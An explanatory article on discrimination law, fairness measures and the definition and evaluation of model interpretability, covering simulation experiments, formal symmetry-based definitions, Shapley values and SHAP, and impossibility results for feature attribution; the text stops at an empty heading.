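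The law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral-looking rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage compared with others in a similar situation. An organisation can defend such a rule by showing that it is a suitable and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A fairness measure can quantify the disadvantage but not establish whether the aim justifies it. The ban on direct discrimination also limits the technical remedies. Setting a different cut-off for each ethnic group, as Chouldechova's argument would allow, would make ethnicity an explicit factor in the decision, which Dutch law permits only in a few exceptional cases.

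Weerts lists four choices behind any comparison: which outcomes to compare, which characteristics to include, which population to use and how large a gap calls for action. Each is a legal and moral judgement as well as a technical one. When Amsterdam chose between the false positive share and the false positive rate, it was choosing whether the population should be all applicants or only those with nothing to investigate. Under the law, the comparison is between people in similar situations, which arguably favours the false positive rate.

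In her view, conditional group fairness is the closest match to the European Union's test for indirect discrimination. It compares groups after accounting for a factor that might explain the gap between them. In her example, an algorithm selects 60% of male job applicants and 33% of female ones. Among applicants with little experience, it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, and among those with a lot of experience, it selects 80% of both. Experience seems to explain most of the gap. For these rates to be consistent, more than nine in ten of the women must have little experience. If the job does not need much experience, or if women lacked it because earlier employers had turned them away, adjusting for experience hides the problem. Someone has to decide whether experience is a legitimate factor before using the calculation to judge fairness.

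Weerts is also sceptical of building a fairness measure into a model as a constraint. An employer who wants to select equal shares of men and women could find better ways to recognise qualified women or reject qualified men at random, and the measure would be the same. She says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that "there are a billion ways to achieve that", and many have nothing to do with the reason for wanting equality. A policy adviser at the Institute told the university magazine that regulators should therefore consider the wider context as well as measures of bias.

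Human rights campaigners go further, and Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) gives lawyers, judges and officials arguments for challenging states' use of risk profiling in high-risk areas. Weerts partly agrees with Amnesty but thinks careful profiling should be possible in some cases. She doubts that it is always worthwhile, and suggests that governments might do better to prevent fraud.

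De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare and had not applied. Weerts analyzes a similar case, in which an agency looks for people missing out on an allowance. The agency cares most about equal false negative rates, because a missed person goes without money, whereas a wrong flag takes up some of an official's time. Amsterdam could have used much the same data to find eligible people, but it would have needed a different definition of fairness.

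## Interpretability as a person's ability to predict a model

An auditor can calculate the fairness measures above from records of what a system did to whom, without knowing how the system works. Interpretability concerns people's understanding of the system, and researchers use the term in several ways. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) sorts these meanings into two groups. The first, transparency, concerns how a model works and has three versions. The second, post-hoc explanation, covers what a person can learn about a finished model from a description, a picture or a similar case.

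| Meaning | What a person can do | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | Work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time | A list of thousands of rules |
| Decomposability | Give a plain meaning to each input, parameter and calculation | A simple model whose inputs engineers have heavily processed |
| Algorithmic transparency | Know how the training procedure will behave on new data | A deep neural network |
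| Post-hoc explanation | Learn something useful about a decision afterwards | A plausible account that is false |

According to Lipton, whether linear models are more interpretable than neural networks, as people often say, depends on what "interpretable" means. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. With thousands of inputs, it can be harder to follow than a small neural network. Its weights can also be misleading. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Human beings lack all three kinds of transparency. Nobody can trace a doctor's diagnosis through her neurons, so patients rely on the reasons she gives, which may not be how she reached it. Lipton therefore wants anyone who calls a model interpretable to say which meaning they intend and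 show that the model fits it.

Simulatability is the easiest of these meanings to measure, but the measure depends on what the person has to do. A decision tree with 1,023 yes-or-no questions may need only ten of them for any one case, so a person could easily work out each answer without understanding the whole tree. Lipton's version requires the person to step through the model's calculation. The experiments described below are less strict and let the person predict the output by any method.

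### Three kinds of evaluation

Suppose a bank wants to know whether its loan officers can understand a new credit model. The most direct test is to give them the model and check whether they catch more mistakes or make better decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this application-grounded evaluation. They suggest comparing the model's explanations with ones people have written, since those might help the officers just as much.

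Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task, so members of the public can stand in for experts. Functionally grounded evaluation uses no people and scores the model on a proxy for interpretability, such as how few rules it contains. This costs less, but Doshi-Velez and Kim think it is most appropriate after experiments with people have shown that the proxy matters.

Two of the simplified tasks measure prediction directly. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says what would have to change for the model to give a different one.

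### Scoring a prediction

Suppose the bank's model approves applicants who have a steady job and either savings or no missed payments. Ana, a customer, has read an explanation of the model and believes it approves people with a steady job and no missed payments.

| Steady job | Savings | Missed payment | Model | Ana's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Approve | Approve |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Approve | Reject |
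| Yes | No | No | Approve | Approve |
| Yes | No | Yes | Reject | Reject |
| No | Either | Either | Reject (four cases) | Reject (four cases) |

Write $m(x_i)$ for the model's output on case $i$ and $p(x_i)$ for Ana's prediction. Her forward simulation score is the share of the $n$ cases on which the two agree:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[p(x_i) = m(x_i)\right] = \frac{7}{8} = 87.5\%$$

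The model rejects five of the eight kinds of applicant, so someone who knew nothing about it and always said "reject" would score 62.5%. Ana's score is two thirds of the way from 62.5% to 100%. Her score also depends on who applies. If 30% of the bank's real applicants have a steady job, savings and a missed payment, she will predict only 70% of its decisions correctly.

Counterfactual simulation can reveal a gap in Ana's understanding that the first score does not measure. The model has rejected an applicant with a steady job, no savings and a missed payment. When asked what would have changed the decision, Ana correctly says a clean payment record, but this doesn't help the applicant, who can't undo the missed payment. The applicant could start saving, but Ana does not know that this would help.

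A person can also score high without understanding the model. A model that rejects everybody is perfectly predictable, and a person who knows the right answers can predict an accurate model without knowing anything about it. If a doctor and a diagnostic model are each right on 95% of the same yes-or-no cases, they must agree on at least 90% of them. The cases the model gets wrong are the main test of whether the doctor understands it.

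### Visible and hidden models of apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest experiments on this question. They tested whether two features that supposedly make a model interpretable, having few inputs and showing its workings, help people use it. In four experiments with preregistered hypotheses, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model.

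In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups of about 250. One group had no model. The other four saw a model with two or eight input features and with visible or hidden weights. Everybody saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the rounded predictions were the same in every group for all but one of the test apartments. Any difference in behaviour on those apartments therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

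Participants first practised on ten apartments, seeing the model's prediction and the real price of each. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

Showing people a model's workings helped them predict it only when the workings were simple. People who saw the two-feature model with its weights visible predicted it best, as the researchers had expected. Those who saw all eight weights did worst, behind even those who saw no weights. The researchers had not planned to compare those last two groups, but the next experiment gave the same result.

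Being better able to predict the model did not lead people to rely on it more. On ordinary apartments, people with the visible two-feature model deviated from its predictions about as much as people with the hidden eight-feature model did. Both groups would have done better, on average, by copying the model. In the first experiment, people expressed slightly more confidence in the visible two-feature model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but the difference was not significant in the second experiment.

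The third experiment used a finer measure of trust, called weight of advice. If $u_1$ is a person's estimate before seeing the model's prediction $m$, and $u_2$ is their estimate afterwards, then

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Someone who guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and moves to $900,000 has a weight of 0.5. Again the researchers found no significant difference in weight between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. Relabelling the hidden model "Human Expert" made no significant difference either.

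The results on catching mistakes were more surprising. The visible two-feature model used this formula:

$$\text{price} = \$350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + \$1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - \$260{,}000$$

The formula has an obvious weakness, since it adds $350,000 for every bathroom however few bedrooms there are. The researchers tested it on a real apartment with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet, which had sold for $649,000 but which the formula prices at $1,190,000. They also invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, which the formula prices at $1,516,000. People who could see the weights gave estimates closer to the inflated price of the invented apartment than people who could not, but for the real apartment the groups' estimates differed from the formula's price by similar amounts.

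| Experiment | People | What was new | Effect of visible weights on catching the mistake with three bathrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Harmful |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, close to typical US prices | Harmful |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they met the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Harmful without the warning, no significant difference with it |

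Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that information overload caused the harm. People busy with the weights may not notice that an apartment has three bathrooms and one bedroom. The researchers also considered anchoring, the tendency to stick close to a number already in mind. In the first two experiments, people had just written down their guess of the model's prediction, and those who understood the formula had guessed too high. This anchoring cannot be the whole explanation, because the harm remained in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing step. Overload fits all four results, although none of the experiments measured it directly.

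This is strong evidence about a narrow situation. The samples were large and the main results recurred, but the participants were members of the public paid $1 to $2.50 to judge prices in one neighbourhood. Experts with more time might behave differently. The researchers, for example, read the weights, spotted the problem with bathrooms and built their test around it.

The people who best predicted the model were therefore in one of the groups that were worse at catching its largest mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues treat interpretability as something nobody can observe directly. Researchers can change the number of features or the visibility of the weights and measure what people then do. If those behaviours change in different directions, a single interpretability score will hide the difference.

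### When predicting the model is the wrong test

Doshi-Velez and Kim left open which simplified tasks reflect what happens in real ones. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared simplified tasks with real ones. They showed people 24 photographs of meals and simulated an AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. It explained its judgments with either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

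One group predicted what the AI would decide. A second group of 102 people judged the meals themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with explanations, and the rest saw only the recommendation or had no AI.

| | Predicting the AI (183 people) | Judging the meals (65 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the AI that showed similar meals | 62% | 37% |
| Trusted that AI more | 58% | 35% |
| Correct answers with similar meals | 64% | 78% when the AI was right, 63% when it was wrong |
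| Correct answers with ingredient lists | 64% | 81% when the AI was right, 48% when it was wrong |

People judging meals overruled the AI's mistakes far more often when they saw similar meals than when they saw ingredient lists. A researcher who ran only the prediction task would have missed this difference and concluded that the two explanations were equally informative. Asking people which they liked would not have helped, because most preferred the ingredient lists. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

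They think the reason is mental effort. To predict an AI from its explanation, people have to study the explanation, but someone judging a meal can skip it and accept the recommendation. In a small follow-up that fits this account, 11 people judged meals while thinking aloud, which presumably made them pay more attention. Eight preferred the similar meals, as most people in the prediction task had.

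The prediction task had its own flaw. Participants could see the true fat content of each meal, so they could have matched the AI 75% of the time by ignoring the explanation and giving the true answer. They matched it only 64% of the time, probably because many of them studied the explanations and drew the wrong conclusion. A task on which people score lower for paying attention is a poor measure of understanding. A better-designed prediction task might have shown a difference between the two explanations.

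In the judging task, people scored 46% on their own, 68% with the AI's recommendation and 74% when they also had an explanation. Even with explanations, they did no better than the AI would have done alone.

### Two routes to the same answer

Experiments of this kind give a score for particular people on particular cases. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, turned the idea behind them into a definition. Let $m$ be the model and $h$ the person's mental model, meaning their own way of getting from a description of a case to an answer. Let $\tau$ be a translation from the model's variables into words that the person understands. The model is interpretable for that person if

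$$\tau(m(x)) = h(\tau(x)) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

The left side runs the model and translates its output. The right side translates the input and lets the person work out the answer. Barbiero and colleagues call this property inference equivariance.

In their example, a model sorts pictures of digits using two variables. The translation maps $X_1 = 1$ to "it is a one", $X_2 = 1$ to "it is red" and $Y = 1$ to "it is even".

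| Picture | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | Model's output $Y$ | Translated output | Person's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A red zero | 0 | 1 | 1 | Even | Even |
| A zero in another colour | 0 | 0 | 1 | Even | Even |
| A one in another colour | 1 | 0 | 0 | Odd | Odd |

The two routes agree in every row of the table, but two yes-or-no variables allow four combinations, and the table has no row for a red 1. The person would call a red 1 odd. If the model has learned that red digits are even, it will call it even, and the equation will fail for this untested case.

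A model can also satisfy the equation on only some inputs. Barbiero and colleagues call such a model partially interpretable, and the share of inputs on which it agrees with the person is the simulation score from the loan example. The definition always refers to a particular person. In principle, somebody could find a translation and a mental model to fit any function, so a model that is interpretable to a statistician may not be interpretable to her patients.

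### More cases than anyone can check

It is possible to prove that the equation holds by trying every input when there are two variables, but not when there are many. A 10-by-10-pixel black-and-white image has $2^{100}$ possible versions, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. A computer checking a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years, and a person would have to supply an answer for each one.

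Language models have even more possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token prompts. Their outputs are also harder to compare with a person's predictions, since a person may correctly expect a chatbot to refuse a request without guessing a single word of its reply. Under the definition, the translation $\tau$ must therefore sort replies into categories such as "refuses" and "complies", and coarser categories make the same chatbot easier to predict.

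Sampling gives an estimate instead of a proof. If a person and a model agree on 1,000 randomly chosen cases, one can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than about 0.3% of cases like those. That may be enough for sorting post, but a random sample would probably miss rare cases, such as an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

### Information, concepts and structure

*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) keeps the equation and adds three conditions, each meant to fix a weakness in it. The paper calls the equation and the three conditions symmetries because each describes something that stays the same under a change, as a circle looks the same when rotated.

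The information condition deals with the number of cases. It requires a short summary $Z$ of the input that keeps everything relevant to the output $Y$. In symbols,

$$I(Y; X \mid Z) = 0$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much information one variable gives about another. The equation means that once a person knows $Z$, the full input $X$ gives no more information about the output. If ten yes-or-no facts summarise the 100 pixels, the person has 1,024 cases to check instead of $10^{30}$.

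The concept condition rules out bad translations. Barbiero and colleagues define a concept as a set of words together with exactly the objects that those words fit. Translating "black" as the French "noir" is sound because both words fit the same objects, while "un" (one) fits different ones. Without this condition, a model could pass by making two errors that cancel out. Suppose it labels every zero "one" and every one "zero", and then calls everything labelled "one" even. All its answers about odd and even would be right, but a person who trusted its labels would misunderstand the model.

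The structure condition requires the model to combine concepts in a way that the person can reason about. Barbiero and colleagues imagine a student who can think only in weighted sums. Suppose a bank's fraud model flags a payment when exactly one of two things is abroad, the customer's card or the customer's phone. The student tries to reproduce it by starting with $b$ points, adding $w_1$ if the card is abroad and $w_2$ if the phone is, and flagging any total above zero. To flag the two suspicious cases she needs

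$$w_1 + b > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad w_2 + b > 0$$

which add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$. To leave the two innocent cases alone she needs

$$b \le 0 \quad \text{and} \quad w_1 + w_2 + b \le 0$$

which add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2b \le 0$. No set of points does both, so the model is not interpretable for her. A researcher who can also reason with a rule that changes when both things are true has no difficulty. Nor would the student, if she had the concept "card and phone are in different places". The result of the structure test therefore depends on which concepts the person already has.

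If a person can perfectly predict the first part of a model, and the second part from the first's output, then she can predict the whole, provided she can keep both steps in mind. But errors accumulate, so someone who predicts each of ten steps correctly 90% of the time will get all ten right in only about 35% of cases, if her errors are independent.

Several popular methods fail these conditions. Feature attributions, including Shapley values, fail the information condition because they describe the original inputs and do not guarantee a shorter summary. A decision tree that works on individual pixels fails the concept condition because a single pixel means nothing to people. Concept bottleneck models satisfy the concept condition by design, since they first label an input with human-chosen concepts and then base the answer on those labels.

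The information condition moves part of the difficulty from predicting the answer to predicting the facts behind it. A person may be able to predict the answer perfectly from ten facts about an image and still have no idea which facts the model will detect in it. To be sure that the model applies "round" to exactly the images that she would, somebody has to compare their labels on all $10^{30}$ images. Comparing only a sample leaves some uncertainty.

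### Turning the conditions into penalties

In June 2026 the group published a broader theory, *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues). It starts from three premises about a person with a fixed vocabulary and limited time. Each concept must mean the same thing in the model as it does to the person, the model's output must depend only on those concepts, and the model must combine them in ways the person can follow.

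Each premise leads to a penalty that a computer can calculate. The first penalty is based on changes in scores rather than single scores. If a person thinks that one apple is larger than another, the model's score for "size" should also be higher for the first apple, and the penalty applies when it is not. The third penalty depends on what the person can follow. For someone who reasons linearly, the value at any point should equal the average of the values at points equally far on either side. The function $f(c) = c$ meets this condition, since the average of 2 and 4 is 3, but $f(c) = c^2$ does not, since the average of 4 and 16 is 10 while $3^2$ is 9.

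An engineer can add these penalties to a model's training or choose a design that satisfies the premises automatically. Barbiero and colleagues built language models in this way that performed as well as equivalent ordinary ones. They conclude that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability comes from how people design models. Their accuracy result doesn't show whether a person can predict what such a language model will write. Testing that requires an experiment like the one with the apartments.

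### The person inside the definition

All these versions need a description of the person. The paper with four conditions says that the properties of a user's mental models are "assumed to be given", and its successor takes the user's concepts and limits as premises. These assumptions make the mathematics possible, but they skip the part that is hardest to measure.

The formal definition requires only that the person could hold a suitable mental model, not that they use it. Anyone who can add two weighted numbers could have calculated the result of the visible apartment formula exactly, so the model meets the definition for them. Participants who saw the formula still made errors in predicting the model, though smaller ones than the other groups made.

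People's reasoning also shifts with the situation. Participants responded differently to the same formula when they saw a warning in red text or had the chance to make their own estimate first. Buçinca and colleagues found that people preferred different explanations for different tasks. A description of someone's mental models that is accurate in a quiet setting may be wrong in a busy emergency ward.

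A researcher could try to measure a person's mental model by giving them many cases and recording their answers. This is a simulation experiment and has the same difficulties as the experiments above. The definition depends on the results of such experiments, so it cannot replace them.

Defining interpretability as a person's ability to predict a model requires someone to choose a description of how a person thinks. Differential privacy also requires a choice, but only of a single number, and its guarantee holds whatever an attacker knows or believes.

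### Whether to look for a definition at all

According to Barbiero and colleagues, Kevin Murphy wrote in a 2023 textbook that interpretability has no universal mathematical definition "and there never will be". The usual reason given is that what counts as interpretable depends on the user and the task. For example, a regulator asking why a bank refused one loan needs something different from an engineer looking for a bug.

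Current usage gives Murphy some support. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, use "interpretability" for how well people can understand a model's structure, and "explainability" for how well they can connect it to what physicists already know. They acknowledge that the field has not settled whether these are good definitions. A model with a clear structure but meaningless variables could be interpretable under their usage, but not under the concept condition.

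Barbiero and colleagues answer that a definition can be universal even if its results vary from person to person, because the person is a variable in it. This is fair, since "within arm's reach" has an exact meaning even though what is within reach depends on whose arm it is. But it shows only that a general definition is possible, not that this one is right. They accept that researchers may discover properties that call for further conditions, and they themselves went from one condition in 2025 to four and then three premises in 2026.

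The philosopher Maya Krishnan objects in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people can pursue the goals behind interpretability directly. Amsterdam, for example, found bias in its welfare model by counting wrongful flags, and it would have found the same bias in a model that nobody could understand. A bank that wants to make fair loans can measure fairness, and a definition of interpretability would add little.

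Krishnan's approach works well when people can say what they want to test, but less well for problems that nobody has thought of, which were Doshi-Velez and Kim's main reason for wanting interpretability. Lipton describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die and rated those with asthma as lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated asthma patients more aggressively. The model would have passed an accuracy test, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to treat first would have endangered those patients. A doctor who could see how the model treated asthma would have objected at once. Krishnan's approach can handle this problem, but only after somebody has noticed it.

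Barbiero and colleagues defend their definition mainly on practical grounds. They argue that earlier definitions gave designers no instructions and testers nothing to verify. Because their own definition has separate conditions, designers can tell from a failed prediction what to fix. If people misread the model's concepts, the designer can rename or retrain those concepts, and if the formula has too many terms, the designer can simplify it.

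The apartment experiments offer a rough test of that advice. Eight visible weights were too many for most people to combine, so a designer following the structure condition would have cut the model to two. Bathrooms and square feet are familiar concepts, and a weighted sum of two numbers is a very simple formula. The result would have been the model whose outputs people predicted best. To help people catch its mistakes, the designer would also have needed to add the warning about unusual apartments, which none of the conditions requires.

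## Interpretability from axioms: Shapley values

Another approach defines interpretability without referring to the person who receives the explanation. Its supporters list the properties, called axioms, that any good explanation should have, and then prove that only one method satisfies them all. The best-known example is a feature attribution method, which gives each input feature a share of the credit for an output. It comes from a theorem that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 about how people who earn something together should divide it.

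### Dividing the credit

Suppose an insurer's model predicts that a driver who is under 25 and owns a sports car will cost $150 a month. It predicts $100 for an older driver with an ordinary car, which leaves a difference of $50 to explain. Being under 25 adds $10 on its own, owning a sports car adds $20 on its own, and the two together add $50.

Let $v(S)$ be the amount that a group of features $S$ adds, $N$ the set of all $n$ features, and $\phi_i(v)$ the share that feature $i$ receives. Shapley's axioms are usually stated as four.

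| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The shares add up to the total | $\sum_i \phi_i(v) = v(N)$ |
| Symmetry | Two features that always add the same amount get equal shares | If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every $S$ without $i$ and $j$, then $\phi_i(v) = \phi_j(v)$ |
| Dummy | A feature that never adds anything gets nothing | If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$, then $\phi_i(v) = 0$ |
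| Additivity | If two sets of amounts are added together, so are the shares | $\phi_i(v + w) = \phi_i(v) + \phi_i(w)$ |

Shapley himself had three, because he combined the efficiency and dummy axioms into one, as Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* sets out. Only one rule satisfies them all:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

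The term in square brackets is what feature $i$ adds when it joins the group $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The formula therefore averages what $i$ adds over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 10 | 40 |
| B, then A | 30 | 20 |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

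Youth gets $20 of the credit and the sports car gets $30.

*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) includes a standard proof that no other rule satisfies the axioms. The proof breaks the problem into simpler ones. Here the $50 consists of $10 for youth, $20 for the car and $20 that appears only when both are present. The dummy and efficiency axioms give the first amount to A and the second to B, and symmetry splits the third equally. Additivity then allows the shares to be added, which again gives $20 for A and $30 for B.

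Additivity is the hardest axiom to defend. Without it, a rule could give A and B $25 each and still satisfy the other three. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that a well-known game theory textbook calls the axiom "mathematically convenient" and less innocuous than the others. Additivity makes sense for a model that sums the outputs of several smaller models, but many models don't work that way.

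### From players to input features

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned this into a widely used explanation method called SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They considered explanations of the form

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. Six existing methods already had this form. Lundberg and Lee asked for three properties. Local accuracy means that the shares add up to the model's actual output. Missingness means that an absent feature gets no credit. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every group, its share does not fall. They concluded that only Shapley values have all three, so any other method of this form must violate local accuracy or consistency.

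The theorem needs a small correction, the addition of a symmetry condition. Lundberg and Lee left symmetry out because they thought it was redundant, but a rule that always counts youth first, giving $10 to youth and $40 to the car, also has all three properties. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves uniqueness with a symmetry condition included.

Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation. The number of feature groups doubles with each new feature, so two features form four groups, but the 15 in Amsterdam's welfare model would form 32,768. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows a fast method that works for every model. Most software therefore estimates the values from a sample of groups or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

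### What it means for a feature to be absent

In the insurance example, "without the sports car" meant "with an ordinary car", because the comparison was with one particular driver. SHAP compares a prediction with the model's average prediction, so it needs a prediction for a driver whose car is unknown. Most models cannot run with an input missing, and the axioms do not specify what to put in its place.

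Researchers mainly use two methods. The conditional method averages the model's output over people who share the known features:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

The marginal method keeps the known features fixed and fills in the others from people chosen at random, whether or not they resemble the person in question:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})\right]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is the input to explain, $X$ is a randomly chosen input and $\bar{S}$ is the set of absent features. In both cases, subtracting the average prediction gives what a group of features adds.

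*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how much the choice matters. In its example, a model has two features that are always equal, both 1 half the time and both 0 otherwise. The model uses only the first, so $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. The table gives explanations of the model's output when both features are 1.

| | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
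| Output with neither feature known | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Output with only the first known | 1 | 1 |
| Output with only the second known | 1 | 1/2 |
| Output with both known | 1 | 1 |
| Credit for the first feature | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Credit for the second feature | 1/4 | 0 |

The two methods give different results because of the third row. Anyone who knows that the second feature is 1 can infer that the first is 1 too, so the conditional method splits the credit equally. The marginal method ignores this connection and gives the second feature no credit.

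Both columns satisfy all of Shapley's axioms. The dummy axiom applies to the function $v$, and under the conditional method the second feature does change $v$, although it never changes the model's output. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that this variety of methods makes the uniqueness result meaningless. They trained a model of diabetes progression that used only three of ten available features, and the conditional method also gave credit to the other seven. Someone checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature could wrongly conclude that it does. Sundararajan and Najmi propose comparing each input with one baseline, as in the insurance example, and prove a uniqueness result for that version, though someone still has to choose the baseline.

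The conditional method is also sensitive to how people lay out their data. Kumar and colleagues consider adding a column that duplicates an existing one. Suppose the insurer's data records the sports car twice, and the conditional method assigns the same amounts as before to knowing the driver's youth, the car, or both. Youth's share rises from $20 to $23.33, while each copy of the car feature gets $13.33. Youth is now the most important feature, although nothing about the driver or the predictions has changed.

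The weakness of the marginal method is that it runs the model on combinations of feature values that may never occur. In the model with two identical features, it tries inputs where one is 1 and the other is 0. A model's behaviour on such inputs can be arbitrary, and a dishonest developer can exploit that. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminated when given real people's data but not when given the artificial inputs that SHAP generates, so the explanations made the models look fair.

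### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee defend both methods, arguing that each suits a different purpose. Someone refused a loan wants to know how the bank's model works, so a feature that the model ignores should get no credit. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response wants to learn about the disease, so if two genes are active together and the model uses only one, both should still get credit.

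To test the loan case, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and reset the top ones to the average. Resetting the features ranked highest by the marginal method reduced the predicted risk of default much more than resetting those ranked highest by the conditional method. This was almost guaranteed, because the model was linear on the scale they measured, and for such a model a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly the change that resetting it produces. To test the genetic case, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking found more of the 40. However, the marginal method improved when they switched to a model that spreads its weights over related genes, so the biologist could change her model instead of her explanation method.

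Researchers still disagree about which version is standard. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that SHAP's inventors came to favour the marginal version and that the most popular software uses it. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), from the same month, calls the conditional version standard. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method rests on assumptions and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

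### No better than random guessing

Even a user who knows which version produced the numbers may misread them. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers people who use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. Its main theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the output and the average output over some baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's share depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a straight line from a baseline to the input.

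The theorem also assumes that features can vary continuously around the input and that the baseline includes some values outside the small range the user is asking about. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

A model with one feature shows why the problem arises. Suppose a lender scores applicants only by how much of their credit limit they use. The average score is 50, and an applicant who uses 30% scores 70, so completeness forces the attribution to be +20. She wants to know whether using more of her limit or less would raise her score. The score could be rising or falling at 30%, and the average could be 50 in either case, because scores at other usage levels can make up the difference. The attribution is +20 both times, so she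 can't use it to decide.

Now suppose she adopts a rule for turning attributions into advice. Let $a$ be the lowest probability that the rule gives correct advice for any model in which using more helps, and $b$ the lowest probability for any model in which using less helps. The theorem implies that

$$a + b \le 1$$

A coin toss achieves 1/2 + 1/2 and always advising "more" achieves 1 + 0, which is what Bilodeau and colleagues mean by doing no better than random guessing. They prove the same limit for judging whether a small change in a feature affects the output at all. One clinical study had taken Shapley values near zero as a sign that a trial's eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival, but the theorem does not support that inference.

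The limit concerns the worst cases in a very large class of models, so it doesn't mean that SHAP misleads people half the time in practice. Simpler methods can avoid this limit for some questions. For example, the model's slope at the input reliably shows whether a small enough change matters. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that, on average over a family of simple curves, the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

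They then tested neural networks on eight standard data sets. For each one they trained ten networks, picked 20 examples and moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing, both at predicting which direction would raise the output and at identifying features that mattered. On simple tables of data, methods based on local slopes sometimes did better. On images every method was close to random, though a single pixel is a hard test because it seldom matters much. These experiments are better evidence about ordinary use than the theorem. They also support the paper's practical advice to decide exactly what one wants to know and run the model repeatedly to find out.

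*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the theorem unsurprising, since nobody should expect a short list of numbers to capture a highly complex function. It proves that attributions fail even for some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and suggests giving credit to groups of features instead.

### How often methods disagree

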